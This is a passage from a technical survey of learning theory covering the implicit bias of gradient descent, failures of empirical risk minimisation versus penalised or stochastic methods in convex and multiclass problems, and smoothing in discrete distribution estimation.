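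A linear model trained without a penalty can learn from as few examples as a model trained with one. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) covers unpenalised logistic regression on data that some linear rule classifies perfectly. The loss has no minimum, so the weights grow forever, but their direction converges to the one with the largest margin. This happens because the loss on an example falls exponentially with the confidence of its prediction. As the weights grow, the least confident examples dominate the gradient, and each step improves the fit to those examples. Rosset and colleagues had shown in 2004 that, as an L2 penalty tends to zero, the weights of penalised logistic regression approach the same direction.

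However, the margin converges extremely slowly. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the margin can still be below its maximum by an amount of order 1/log t. Going from a million steps to a trillion only halves that gap. The result is also specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam can converge to a different solution.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to networks of any depth in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. Once the training loss is low enough that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, the limit of gradient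 descent as the step size approaches zero.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a large margin, because the margin could start tiny and barely grow. Lyu and Li prove only that the direction of the weights approaches critical points, which satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum but where the margin may be much smaller than the best network's. The margin also grew slowly in practice. After 10,000 passes through the MNIST digits at a fixed learning rate, the normalised margin of a convolutional network had reached only about 0.00018. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012.

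Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved that if a two-layer network has infinitely many units, starting in all possible directions, unpenalised gradient flow reaches the largest possible margin, provided it converges. The limit solves the same L1-constrained problem as the weight-decay solution with a vanishing penalty, so it needs equally few examples. But they did not prove that the flow converges, or show how wide the network must be or how long training takes. Their main proof also requires an activation smoother than the ReLU, and they have only a partial result for the ReLU itself.

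Their experiments suggest that the theory describes finite networks reasonably well. They trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units on data with 15 inputs, two of which determined the label. Training both layers without a penalty gave a lower test error than training only the output layer, which amounts to a kernel method.

### From margins to sample counts

Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, worked out what these margins imply for XOR. With inputs scaled to unit length, the kernel can achieve a margin of at least 1/(50d), and the best network at least 1/√(8d). A sharper margin bound than Wei and colleagues' gives an error of about 1/(nγ²), up to logarithms, where n is the number of examples and γ is the margin. To reach error ε, it is therefore enough to have on the order of d²/ε examples with the kernel's margin,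 or d/ε with the best network's. For d = 100, 1/γ² is at most 25 million for the kernel and 800 for the best network.

Telgarsky proved that standard SGD without a penalty reaches an error of ε with the larger number of examples. He had to use gradient flow on an exponentially wide network, whose hidden units could change in size but not in direction, to reduce that number to d/ε. The table combines his comparison with the later one by Kou and colleagues. It omits constants and, in the first four rows, logarithms.

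| Result | Training | Penalty | Hidden units | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telgarsky | SGD | none | d² | d²/ε |
| Telgarsky | gradient flow, directions fixed | none | d^d | d/ε |
| Chizat and Bach | gradient flow, if it converges | none | infinite | d/ε |
| Wei and colleagues | gradient flow with noise | weight decay | infinite | d/ε |
| Glasgow | SGD in large batches | none | a power of log d | d times a power of log d |
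| Kou and colleagues | SGD using only gradient signs | weight decay | constant | d times a power of log d |

Both sample sizes appear among the unpenalised methods. All the entries are upper bounds, so small-batch SGD may need fewer examples than the d²/ε in the top row.

### Other targets and other distributions

*Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-layer network can learn from fewer examples than a kernel method while reusing a fixed training set. The target is an unknown fourth-degree polynomial of one unknown projection of the input. About d^3.1 examples are enough for the network to reach a small error in a reasonable number of steps, while any kernel that depends only on the inner product of two inputs needs at least d⁴/(log d)⁶. The training adds no penalty or noise, but it holds each unit's input weights at length 1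 and fixes the output weights.

The logarithms again matter in practice, because the kernel's lower bound exceeds d^3.1 only when d is above roughly 500 million. The result is therefore a proof about growth rates. Also, d^3.1 is far more than the d examples that suffice for XOR.

These separations all assume a particular distribution of inputs. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, removed this assumption and settled an open question that Feldman and colleagues had posed the same year. Each input has m blocks of m² bits. Each block has a hidden rule that requires certain bits to have certain values, and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its rule. Barzilai proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns any such target under any input distribution, in time roughly exponential in m^(2/3). A linear predictor on fixed features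 needs a number of features exponential in m.

The algorithm has no penalty in its objective, but it still uses explicit regularisation. It takes one gradient step on the hidden layer, with random noise added to the units' biases so that a few units respond only to useful subsets of the examples. It then trains the output layer by SGD and, whenever the output weights leave a ball of fixed radius, projects them back to the ball's surface. This projection is the constrained form of a squared-norm penalty. It may not be essential, since SGD on a convex loss has similar guarantees without it if the step size is right.

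The result also concerns computation rather than the number of examples. A rule can require each bit to be 1, require it to be 0 or ignore it, so there are at most 3^d possible targets, where d = m³ is the number of inputs. By the bound for finite classes, ERM needs only about 1.1d/ε examples, though finding the minimiser could take far too long. Learned features reduce the time and the number of features needed here, but Barzilai doesn't prove that they reduce the number of examples.

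### What produces the saving

Reducing the number of examples from d² to about d depends on whether the hidden units align with the useful inputs. Weight decay can cause this alignment, but so can small initial weights, as in Glasgow's theorem, or large steps.

*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) isolates the effect of the step size. The target depends on one hidden direction, and SGD takes two consecutive steps on each batch. For suitable targets, small steps require about d^(p−1) examples, where p is the degree of the simplest component of the target, while larger steps require only about d. When p = 4, larger steps alone reduce the number of examples from order d³ to order d. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that a small network with a quadratic activation can learn XOR in about log d large steps, using a number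 of examples proportional to d.

Networks trained without a penalty don't always need fewer examples than a kernel method, however. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reports an experiment with unpenalised gradient descent on a rescaled version of Wei and colleagues' problem, in which the test error was proportional to d²/n, as expected of a kernel method. The experiment was small, with six inputs (d) when the number of examples varied and 64 examples (n) when the number of inputs varied.

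A penalty is most likely to help when the initial weights are large. Chizat and Bach trained an unpenalised network from initial weights with a standard deviation of 40. It first approached the kernel's solution and only much later the largest-margin solution. The weights have to outgrow their initial values, and Lyu and Li show that in a two-layer network their norm eventually grows only as √(log t) after t steps, so doubling the norm means raising the number of steps to the fourth power. Weight decay instead shrinks the initial weights exponentially fast, which fits the advantage that Wei and colleagues saw in their simulation with large initial weights. If training stops at the kernel-like stage, the unpenalised network may well need more examples, even though its eventual solution would not.

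Penalties also make proofs easier. Wei and colleagues only had to compare the objective at two networks to show that their penalised minimiser has a large margin, whereas Chizat and Bach had to assume that training converges. In Kou and colleagues' algorithm, each weight moves by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, or not at all if the gradient is below a threshold. The gradients for weights on irrelevant inputs fall below the threshold, so without weight decay those weights would stay at their random initial values. Weight decay removes them within about log d steps. Starting those weights near zero might have worked too, but the proof would then have to show that the useful weights still grow in the right direction.

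## Are there problems where minimising training error fails and a penalty succeeds?

Some problems can be learned by adding a penalty but not by minimising training error alone, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The clearest cases are convex problems with more parameters than examples, although stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also succeeds on these without a penalty. Ordinary binary classification has no such cases, because no learner needs many fewer examples than ERM in the worst case. When the number of possible labels is unlimited, ERM can fail on problems that are easy to learn, but adding a penalty on the model can fail too.

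### Little to gain with two labels

With two labels, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Linear rules with a threshold on d input variables have VC dimension d + 1. Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2024) recall in *Open Problem* that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that minimising training error (ERM) then needs nearly as few examples as any learner.

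If some model in a class of VC dimension V makes no errors, the best possible learner needs on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the worst case to reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Any rule that minimises training error succeeds with on the order of (V log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. A penalty therefore can't reduce the worst-case number by more than a factor of log(1/ε) times a constant, and log(1/ε) is only 4.6 at ε = 0.01.

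This is consistent with the large savings from L1 penalties, which apply only to the narrower family of sparse rules. ERM restricted to sparse rules would need about as few examples as L1-penalised training, although finding the sparse rule with the fewest training errors can take far too long.

A penalty matters more if the number of examples may depend on the target. Suppose the label is the sign of a polynomial of unknown degree in one input. A polynomial of high enough degree can fit any labels on distinct inputs, so ERM over all degrees may return one that is wrong almost everywhere else. Choosing the lowest degree that fits works, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the true degree. Jafar, Asilis and Dughmi (2025) note in *Local Regularizers Are Not Transductive Learners* that penalties on complexity characterise this weaker, "non-uniform" form of learnability.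 Under the definition used so far, the polynomial problem isn't learnable, because no single number of examples is enough for every degree.

### Convex problems with many parameters

Stochastic convex optimisation is a general model of learning that includes many problems besides predicting labels. The learner chooses a vector w of d parameters whose length is at most 1. Each example z determines a loss f(w, z) that is convex in w and never changes by more than the distance w moves. As before, L̂(w) is the training loss, and the aim is a small excess risk.

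In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan published the first example of ERM failing in this setting. In a simple version, ERM chooses a vector w of length at most 1, and each example is a random list that includes each of the d coordinates with probability one half. The loss is the length of w after setting the unlisted coordinates to zero. The best choice is w = 0, which has no loss on any example. But with a million coordinates and 10 examples, about 977 coordinates appear on none of the lists. A vector with a 1 at one of these coordinates and 0 elsewhere has a training loss of zero, so ERM may return it, but its population loss is one half. Adding a squared-norm penalty of any positive strength makes w = 0 the only minimiser. The penalty therefore prevents a failure that the limit on length does not.

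Minimising training error works for ordinary linear prediction. If the loss depends on w only through w·x, and inputs have length at most 1, every minimiser in the ball has excess risk of at most order 1/√n, whatever the dimension d, for the same reason as in the margin bound for networks. The failures below require losses that depend on w in a more complicated way.

### Why the squared penalty works

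The penalty makes the solution stable, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes it. The argument goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) and applies to every problem in the model.

1. Let ŵ minimise L̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². The squared term makes this objective curve upwards, so at any other w it exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)‖w − ŵ‖².
2. Replace one training example, and let ŵ′ be the new minimiser. Apply step 1 to the old objective at ŵ′ and to the new objective at ŵ, then add the two inequalities. Everything cancels except the losses on the old and new example, each with weight 1/n. This leaves λ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖² ≤ (2/n)‖ŵ − ŵ′‖.
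3. Therefore ‖ŵ − ŵ′‖ is at most 2/(λn), and the loss on any example changes by no more than that.
4. A fresh example differs from a training example only in that training did not use it. The expected population loss of ŵ thus exceeds its expected training loss by at most 2/(λn).
5. The penalty raises the training loss by at most λ/2, since the best w has length at most 1.

The expected excess risk is therefore at most

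2/(λn) + λ/2.

The penalty must be strong enough to keep the solution stable but weak enough to let it fit the data. The best compromise is λ = 2/√n, which bounds the excess risk by 2/√n. An excess risk of 0.1 therefore takes at most 400 examples, or about 100 if we drop the constants, regardless of the number of parameters.

ERM has no such protection. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, give its worst-case excess risk as

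d/n + 1/√n,

up to constants and logarithms. With d = 1,000,000, reaching 0.1 takes up to about 10,000,000 examples, compared with about 100 for the penalised method. ERM's rate is also a lower bound, so the gap in how the numbers grow is real.

### How badly can minimisers fail?

The 2009 construction needs a number of parameters exponential in n, the number of training examples. With a million coordinates, some coordinate is likely to be missing from every list only while n is below about 20. The construction therefore shows that ERM can fail, but gives little evidence that ERM needs many examples in a problem of reasonable size.

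Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the number of parameters to the order of n. A d-dimensional space has exponentially many clearly separated directions, even though only d directions can be perpendicular to one another. Burla and Livni describe a version of his construction with k possible examples, in which each subset of the examples has its own direction. The loss on an example is high at the end of a direction if that direction's subset leaves out the example, and otherwise it stays at its minimum.

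Now suppose that w is the direction whose subset is the training set. Every training example is in the subset, so the training loss is as low as possible. If n is at most k/2, at least half of the possible examples are outside the subset, and the population loss is higher than the minimum by a constant. Each of the 2^k subsets has its own direction, so for every such sample the learner could draw, some direction has minimal training loss but high population loss.

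Feldman's lower bound is d/ε + 1/ε² examples, up to a constant. For seven years the best general upper bound was about d/ε², which comes from requiring the training loss to be close to the population loss for every w at once. In *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) closed the gap by proving that about d/ε + 1/ε² examples are enough for every ERM rule, up to logarithmic factors. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, this lowers the number of examples known to be enough from about 100 million to about 10 million.

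In Feldman's problem, however, w = 0 also minimises the training loss, and it generalises perfectly. The lower bound applies to an ERM rule that happens to choose a minimiser that generalises poorly, so it doesn't rule out that most minimisers generalise well. Some researchers believe this is true of large neural networks, whichever algorithm finds the solution. If it were also true of convex problems, a learner could pick a minimiser at random and do without the penalty.

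Burla and Livni show that minimising training error can fail on convex problems. For every sample size n, they construct a problem with 6n parameters in which, with probability at least one half, every parameter vector w whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess risk above some positive constant. The exact minimiser is unique, so the failure cannot be avoided by choosing a different one.

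The proof has to push training away from w = 0 and towards the bad direction, which depends on the sample. It splits w into two parts. A linear term in the loss makes the first part encode which examples were in the training set. A convex function then links the two parts, so that the loss is lowest when the second part moves in the direction that Feldman's construction assigns to that training set. This move adds nothing to the loss on the training examples, but it raises the loss on at least half of all examples.

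| Construction | Parameters for n examples | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and others, 2009 | exponential in n | the unique exact minimiser |
| Feldman, 2016 | order n | some exact minimisers |
| Burla and Livni, 2026 | 6n | everything within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum |

Near-minimisers matter because no real training run reaches the exact minimum. In the version of the 2009 example with a unique minimiser, solutions within an exponentially small distance of the minimum training loss can generalise. The penalised solution's training loss can exceed the minimum by up to order n^(−1/2). With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, everything within a millionth of the minimum can fail, while some solution within a hundredth of it always succeeds. Burla and Livni leave open what happens between those two distances.

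The theorem's lower bounds on excess risk are small. With the constants chosen in the proof, the bound that holds for every near-minimiser is below 0.0001, and the bound for the exact minimiser is below 0.006. For comparison, moving w from one side of the ball to the other changes the loss by at most 2. The theorem therefore shows that more data doesn't prevent ERM from failing as long as the number of parameters grows too, but it doesn't show that the failure is large.

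The problem is also highly artificial. The population loss is lowest at w = 0, so ignoring the data would be optimal. Burla and Livni stress that their result shows what can happen on some convex problem, not what happens on all of them. They study the worst case because the penalised method succeeds on every problem in the model, and its success can't come from a property shared by all low-loss solutions.

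### The same rate without a penalty

One pass of SGD achieves the rate of the penalised method. Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, restate the standard guarantee, which has a short proof. Start at w = 0, use each example for one step of size η, and return the average of the weight vectors along the way. Let w* be the best vector. Because each example is new, its gradient is on average the gradient of the population loss. Each step therefore reduces the expected squared distance to w* by at least 2η times the current excess risk, minus η². That squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so over n steps the average excess risk is at most

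1/(2ηn) + η/2.

With η = 1/√n this bound is 1/√n, and by convexity the averaged vector does at least as well. So 100 examples are enough for an excess risk of 0.1, constants included. The bound for the penalised method was 400 examples, but since both are upper bounds, this doesn't show that SGD is better.

The proof does not use the training loss. Burla and Livni point out that on some problems SGD's solution has a training loss well above the minimum, so SGD is not even an approximate version of ERM.

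Gradient descent on the full training set can also reach the rate with a carefully chosen step size and stopping time. After T steps of size η, the training loss is within about η + 1/(ηT) of its minimum, and the gap between population and training loss is at most of order η√T + ηT/n. Taking T = n² steps of size n^(−3/2) makes both bounds of order n^(−1/2). With 100 examples, that means 10,000 steps of size 0.001, each using all the examples, for a total of a million gradient evaluations, whereas SGD needs 100.

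The usual choice in optimisation, steps of size 1/√T, does not work. It makes η√T equal to 1, so the bound gives no guarantee, and *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) shows that ordinary gradient descent can in fact do as badly as the worst ERM rule. Long training is harmful even with tiny steps. In another construction, with 6n parameters, Burla and Livni prove that the excess risk of gradient descent is at least of order √(ηT/n^1.5) once ηT exceeds √n. With n = 100 examples, the good stopping point is at ηT = 10, and by about ηT = 1,000 gradient descent can fail completely, ignoring constants. The best known upper bound grows as ηT/n, so the true rate of deterioration is still unknown.

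As in linear regression, 1/(ηT) acts like λ, and both should be about 1/√n. A penalty therefore reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of up to about d compared with ERM run to convergence, but by at most a constant factor compared with SGD or well-stopped gradient descent.

### Is SGD a penalised method in disguise?

SGD may succeed because it behaves as if its objective contained a penalty. The results on early stopping and margins showed that this is often true for linear models. Dauber and colleagues asked whether it holds across stochastic convex optimisation.

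They treat a penalty R(w) as an account of SGD only if SGD makes a sensible trade-off between R and the training loss. At a minimum, no other vector should have a lower penalty than SGD's output and a training loss that is no higher. They prove that for every strongly convex R, including the squared norm, there is a distribution on which SGD violates this condition. A second theorem extends this to any R satisfying mild conditions, which mainly exclude functions that are constant or wildly discontinuous. So no such penalty, fixed before the problem is known, describes what SGD does on all convex problems.

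These two theorems count less against the idea of a hidden penalty than they may seem to. For strongly convex penalties, the shortfall they guarantee is only 10⁻⁷ times the strength of the convexity. Each distribution also consists of one function, so every example is the same and there is nothing to overfit. SGD only ends up at a different minimiser from the one with the smallest penalty.

Their results on penalties that may depend on the distribution bear more directly on generalisation. They rule out strongly convex penalties of this kind as well when there are about as many parameters as examples. They also construct a distribution on which every vector in a huge set has the same training loss and penalty as SGD's solution. ERM over a set this large can fail to generalise, yet SGD picks a vector from it more or less arbitrarily and still does well. Knowing the penalty would therefore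 not be enough to predict that SGD generalises.

Stability is a better candidate for what these methods share. Dauber and colleagues note that SGD is stable in their examples, even though no penalty accounts for it. More generally, Sridharan proved that a problem, convex or not, is learnable if and only if some stable rule approximately minimises the training loss. For every convex problem in the model, training with the squared penalty is such a rule, and so is suitably stopped gradient descent.

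### Many labels: ERM and ordinary penalties both fail

In classification with unlimited labels, minimising training error (ERM) can fail even when the data contain no noise and the problem is easy. In one example, there are a million possible inputs, and each model in the class has a set of 500,000 of them. The model labels every input in its set with the name of the set, and every other input with "none".

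A simple learner answers "none" to everything until the name of a set appears among the training labels, and then it returns the model with that set. If the set has probability p, the learner's error is p when the name has not appeared in n examples, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. For an error of at most ε = 0.1 with probability 1 − δ = 95%, log(1/δ)/ε = 30 examples are enough, regardless of the size of the sets.

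Now suppose that inputs from the true set never occur, so every label is "none". ERM must return a model from the class, and every such model gives 500,000 inputs some other label. After 1,000 examples, ERM can keep those 1,000 inputs out of its set, but the examples don't determine which of the other 999,000 belong in it. If the true set was chosen at random, ERM mislabels about half of all new inputs. In 2014, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz combined problems like this of every size into a single class, for which the simple learner still needs 30 examples but no number of examples is enough for ERM.

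A penalty R(h) on the model h doesn't help with some learnable problems that have more than two labels, because it only changes which member of the class the learner returns. A learner that always returns a member of the class is called proper. Asilis and colleagues observe that any learner that minimises training loss plus an ordinary penalty over the class is proper, so it must fail on some learnable problems. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *Understanding Aggregations of Proper Learners in Multiclass Classification*, found learnable classes that no combination of finitely many proper learners, such as a majority vote, can learn. With two labels, the restriction to proper learners never prevents learning, though it can make learning somewhat less efficient.

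### Penalties that depend on the test input

Local regularisation is a more flexible kind of penalty. It gives each model h a score ψ(h, x) that also depends on the test input x. The scores are fixed before the learner sees any data. To label x, the learner uses the model with the lowest score at x among those that fit the training data perfectly. It may use different models for different inputs, so the resulting predictor need not belong to the class.

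This is enough for the example with a million inputs. Let ψ(h, x) be 0 if h labels x "none", and 1 otherwise. As long as every training label is "none", some model that fits the data will normally label a new input "none" too, so the learner predicts "none". Once the name of a set appears among the labels, only one model fits, and the learner uses it. These predictions are the same as the simple learner's.

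A similar idea works in regression. The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster fits a ridge regression after adding the test input to the data with an imaginary label of zero, which favours models with a small output at that input. Asilis and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy that a modified version of this forecaster outperforms every learner that returns a linear function.

In 2024 Asilis and colleagues asked whether every learnable class has a local regulariser that learns it. If so, classification with many labels would have had a rule almost as simple as ERM, whereas the known general-purpose learners rely on enormous graphs that connect all the possible labellings of the sample. Asilis and colleagues suspected that some learnable class has no such regulariser, and they proposed a candidate.

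Jafar and colleagues gave a partial answer using a different class. They used the transductive learning model, in which an adversary chooses n inputs and a target, one randomly chosen label is hidden, and the learner must predict it from the others. Each model in their class has two bit strings as its only labels. It outputs the first string at positions where the two strings agree and the second where they differ. This borrows from the one-time pad in cryptography, so either string alone gives almost no information about the other.

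The class is easy to learn, because seeing both labels identifies the model, and a learner that has seen only one label can keep predicting it. To show that local regularisers fail, Jafar and colleagues construct four models that differ on the hidden label in a cycle. The first two share one string, the second and third share another, and so on back to the first. Models that share a string fit the same training data when every visible label is that string. A local regulariser is right in all four cases only if its scores at the hidden input rank the first model ahead of the second, the second ahead of the third, the third ahead of the fourth and the fourth ahead of the first. This is impossible, so every local regulariser has an error of at least one quarter on some target, however large n is.

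Learning can be harder in the transductive model than from random examples. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (Dughmi, 2025) gives the example of points in the plane that are positive inside some rectangle and negative outside. When the adversary picks the points, an ERM rule that chooses an arbitrary rectangle consistent with the visible labels can get the hidden label wrong every time. With random examples, the rule's error falls roughly as 1/n. A failure on one hidden point may be harmless if that point has very little probability, and Jafar and colleagues could not extend their proof to random examples.

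### The tournament class

*Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (Hou, July 2026) settled the question with a class that no local regulariser can learn from random examples. Each input is the complete results of a round-robin tournament among q players, in which every pair plays one match and there are no draws. Each model corresponds to one pair of players and labels a tournament with the winner of their match. The learner sees labelled tournaments and has to predict the labels of new ones. The class includes these problems for every q from 3 upwards.

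Learning it takes few examples. If two names have appeared among the labels, those two players are the pair, and all later predictions are correct. If only one name has appeared, the learner keeps predicting it. Hou proves that log(2/δ)/ε examples are enough, whatever the number of players. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 37 examples.

Now consider a distribution in which a player named Ben always wins the match that determines the label, and all other results are coin flips. Every label is "Ben". Each training tournament rules out the other matches that Ben lost, so each of his other matches remains a candidate after n examples with probability 2^(−n). With about 2^n players, roughly one wrong candidate survives alongside the true match. Given a new tournament, a local regulariser picks the surviving match with the lowest score and predicts its winner, which is correct only if Ben won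 that match.

The scores must therefore place the matches Ben won ahead of those he lost. Since the target could involve any player, the same scores must do this for every player. Suppose Ben beat Ana, Cleo beat Ben, and Ana beat Cleo.

| Player | Won against | Lost to | Order the scores must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ana | Cleo | Ana–Ben before Ben–Cleo |
| Cleo | Ben | Ana | Ben–Cleo before Cleo–Ana |
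| Ana | Cleo | Ben | Cleo–Ana before Ana–Ben |

No ranking satisfies all three rows, so at least one of the three players has a lost match ranked ahead of a won one. Two of the eight possible outcomes of three matches form a cycle like this, so in a random tournament, on average, a quarter of all groups of three players force a mistake in the ranking. These mistakes are spread over so many tournaments that the distribution can't give them all negligible weight. Averaged over the possible targets, the error is at least 1/(48e), or about 0.8%.

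The simple learner avoids the problem because it uses the training labels directly. If every label so far is "Ben", it predicts "Ben". A local regulariser can use the training data only to remove models from a ranking fixed in advance, and cannot reorder those that remain.

As with several earlier separations, the proven effect is small. For arbitrarily large n, some target gives an error above 0.38% with probability above 0.19%. The failure also depends on the number of players growing with the sample. With a million players, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ models, and by the bound for finite classes, about 300 examples are enough for even plain ERM to reach an error of 0.1 with probability 95%. That is eight times the 37 that the simple learner needs. No number of examples is enough for ERM on every target, but only because the class has no limit on q.

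Hou's theorem applies to scores fixed without looking at the sample. Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *Regularization and Optimal Multiclass Learning*, showed that penalties whose scores may also depend on the unlabelled training inputs can learn every learnable class with a nearly optimal number of examples. A learner that fully knows how the inputs are distributed doesn't even need to return models outside the class. Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data*, proved that some proper learner is then always optimal, and that it follows a randomised penalty that depends on the distribution. In the example with a million inputs, a learner that knew which 500,000 inputs occur could, after seeing only "none", return the model whose set contains the other 500,000 and make no errors.

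## Does smoothing reduce the samples needed to estimate a probability distribution?

Smoothing greatly reduces the number of samples needed when the error measure heavily penalises a wrong estimate of zero, but under other measures it saves little or nothing. In the second sense of learning a distribution, a learner estimates the probability of each of k symbols, such as the letters of an alphabet, from n independent samples. ERM's failure here is much simpler than in the convex and many-label problems, since it needs only two symbols.

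### Adding imaginary counts

Write Nᵢ for the number of times symbol i appears and qᵢ for its estimated probability. Under logarithmic loss, the training loss is −(1/n) Σ Nᵢ log qᵢ, and the raw frequencies Nᵢ/n minimise it. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. A natural penalty on small probabilities is R(q) = −Σ log qᵢ, which grows without limit as any qᵢ approaches zero. With strength λ = β/n, the penalised objective is

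−(1/n) Σ (Nᵢ + β) log qᵢ.

This is the old training loss with β added to every count, so its minimiser is

qᵢ = (Nᵢ + β)/(n + kβ).

The penalty acts like β imaginary samples of each symbol, just as the squared penalty in the single-mean example acted like imaginary measurements of zero. It pulls the estimates towards 1/k, but less strongly as n grows. Setting β = 1 gives add-one smoothing, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, notes that Laplace derived it by what we would now call a Bayesian argument, treating all distributions as equally likely in advance.

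Suppose 10 samples contain A seven times, B three times and C never, while the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two common measures of the error are the total variation distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy. If pᵢ is the true probability and qᵢ is the estimate, the total variation distance is half the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ|, which equals the largest error in the probability of any event. The KL divergence is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which equals the excess risk under logarithmic loss.

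| Estimate | A | B | C | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequencies | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.100 | infinite |
| Add-one smoothing | 0.615 | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.003 |

If C were impossible and the true probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, the raw frequencies would be exactly right, and add-one smoothing would have a total variation error of 0.085.

### KL divergence: from infinity to (k − 1)/(2n)

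The expected KL divergence of raw frequencies is infinite whenever at least two symbols are possible, because one of them may not appear in the sample. This infinite value can exaggerate how poorly raw frequencies perform. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of seeing only one side is about two in a million, yet it makes the expectation infinite.

Ignoring unlikely samples doesn't rescue raw frequencies, however. If a symbol has probability 0.01/n, a sample of size n misses it 99% of the time. Such a distribution exists for every n, so no number of samples is enough for raw frequencies on all distributions. Add-one smoothing, by contrast, has a finite bound with a short proof:

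1. The logarithm is concave, so the expected KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the expected value of Σ pᵢ · pᵢ/qᵢ.
2. Substituting qᵢ = (Nᵢ + 1)/(n + k) turns that expected value into (n + k) Σ pᵢ² E[1/(Nᵢ + 1)].
3. For a binomial count, E[1/(Nᵢ + 1)] is at most 1/((n + 1)pᵢ).
4. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the expected KL divergence is at most log((n + k)/(n + 1)), or log(1 + (k − 1)/(n + 1)).

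With 1,000 symbols, about 9,500 samples therefore bring the expected divergence down to 0.1, whatever the distribution. The best possible rule needs about half as many. The minimax rate is (k − 1)/(2n) for large n, and a rule whose β varies with the count attains it, as van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025) recount in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*.

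Raw frequencies reach the same (k − 1)/(2n) if the distribution stays fixed while n grows and no symbol is too rare. Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of raw frequencies is of order (k + log(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every symbol has probability at least 32 log(k/δ)/n. For k = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, every symbol must have an expected count of at least about 317. The constant 32 is probably larger than necessary. Smoothing helps because the sample may miss some symbols, so it adds little once all symbols are common.

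The right amount of smoothing also depends on how certain the user wants to be. A symbol with probability log(1/δ)/n is missing from the sample with probability about δ. Smoothing then gives it a probability of about β/n, so it contributes roughly

(log(1/δ)/n) · log(log(1/δ)/β)

to the divergence. Raising β lowers this cost but distorts the other estimates. Mourtada proves that the larger of 1 and log(1/δ)/k is an optimal choice of β up to constants. With two symbols and δ = one in a million, that is about 7 imaginary samples of each.

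Early stopping can also keep probabilities above zero. Suppose the estimates are proportional to exp(zᵢ), and gradient descent starts with every zᵢ at zero and reduces the unpenalised training loss. The estimated probability of an unseen symbol then falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step size times the number of steps. Stopping when t is about n leaves it at order 1/n, much like add-one smoothing. Avoiding zeros therefore doesn't require a penalty, though this doesn't prove that early stopping has the same worst-case guarantee.

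### Other measures of error

In total variation, setting a probability of p to zero adds at most p to the error. Missing a rare symbol therefore adds little error, which leaves little for smoothing to correct. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2014) shows that raw frequencies have the best possible worst-case error, including the constant, when the number of symbols is fixed and the number of samples is large. For 1,000 symbols and a target error of 0.1, the paper's formula gives about 15,900 samples, and no smoothing rule can lower the leading term of the worst-case error.

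The squared distance Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² falls in between. Kamath, Orlitsky and colleagues (2015), in *On Learning Distributions from their Samples*, determined the best possible error for this measure, and *Distribution Estimation with Side Information* (2026) gives the optimal rule as adding √n/k to each count. The rule's expected error is the same for every distribution, because the bias is largest where the variance is smallest. With 81 samples, the rule matches the worst-case error of raw frequencies with 100. To match raw frequencies with 10,000 samples, it needs 9,801, so the relative saving shrinks from 19% to 2%.

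| Measure | Worst case, raw frequencies | Worst case, best rule | Samples saved out of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | infinite | about (k − 1)/(2n) | no finite n is enough without smoothing |
| Squared distance | (1 − 1/k)/n | (1 − 1/k)/(√n + 1)² | 2√n − 1 |
| Total variation | about √((k − 1)/(2πn)) | about √((k − 1)/(2πn)) | none to leading order |

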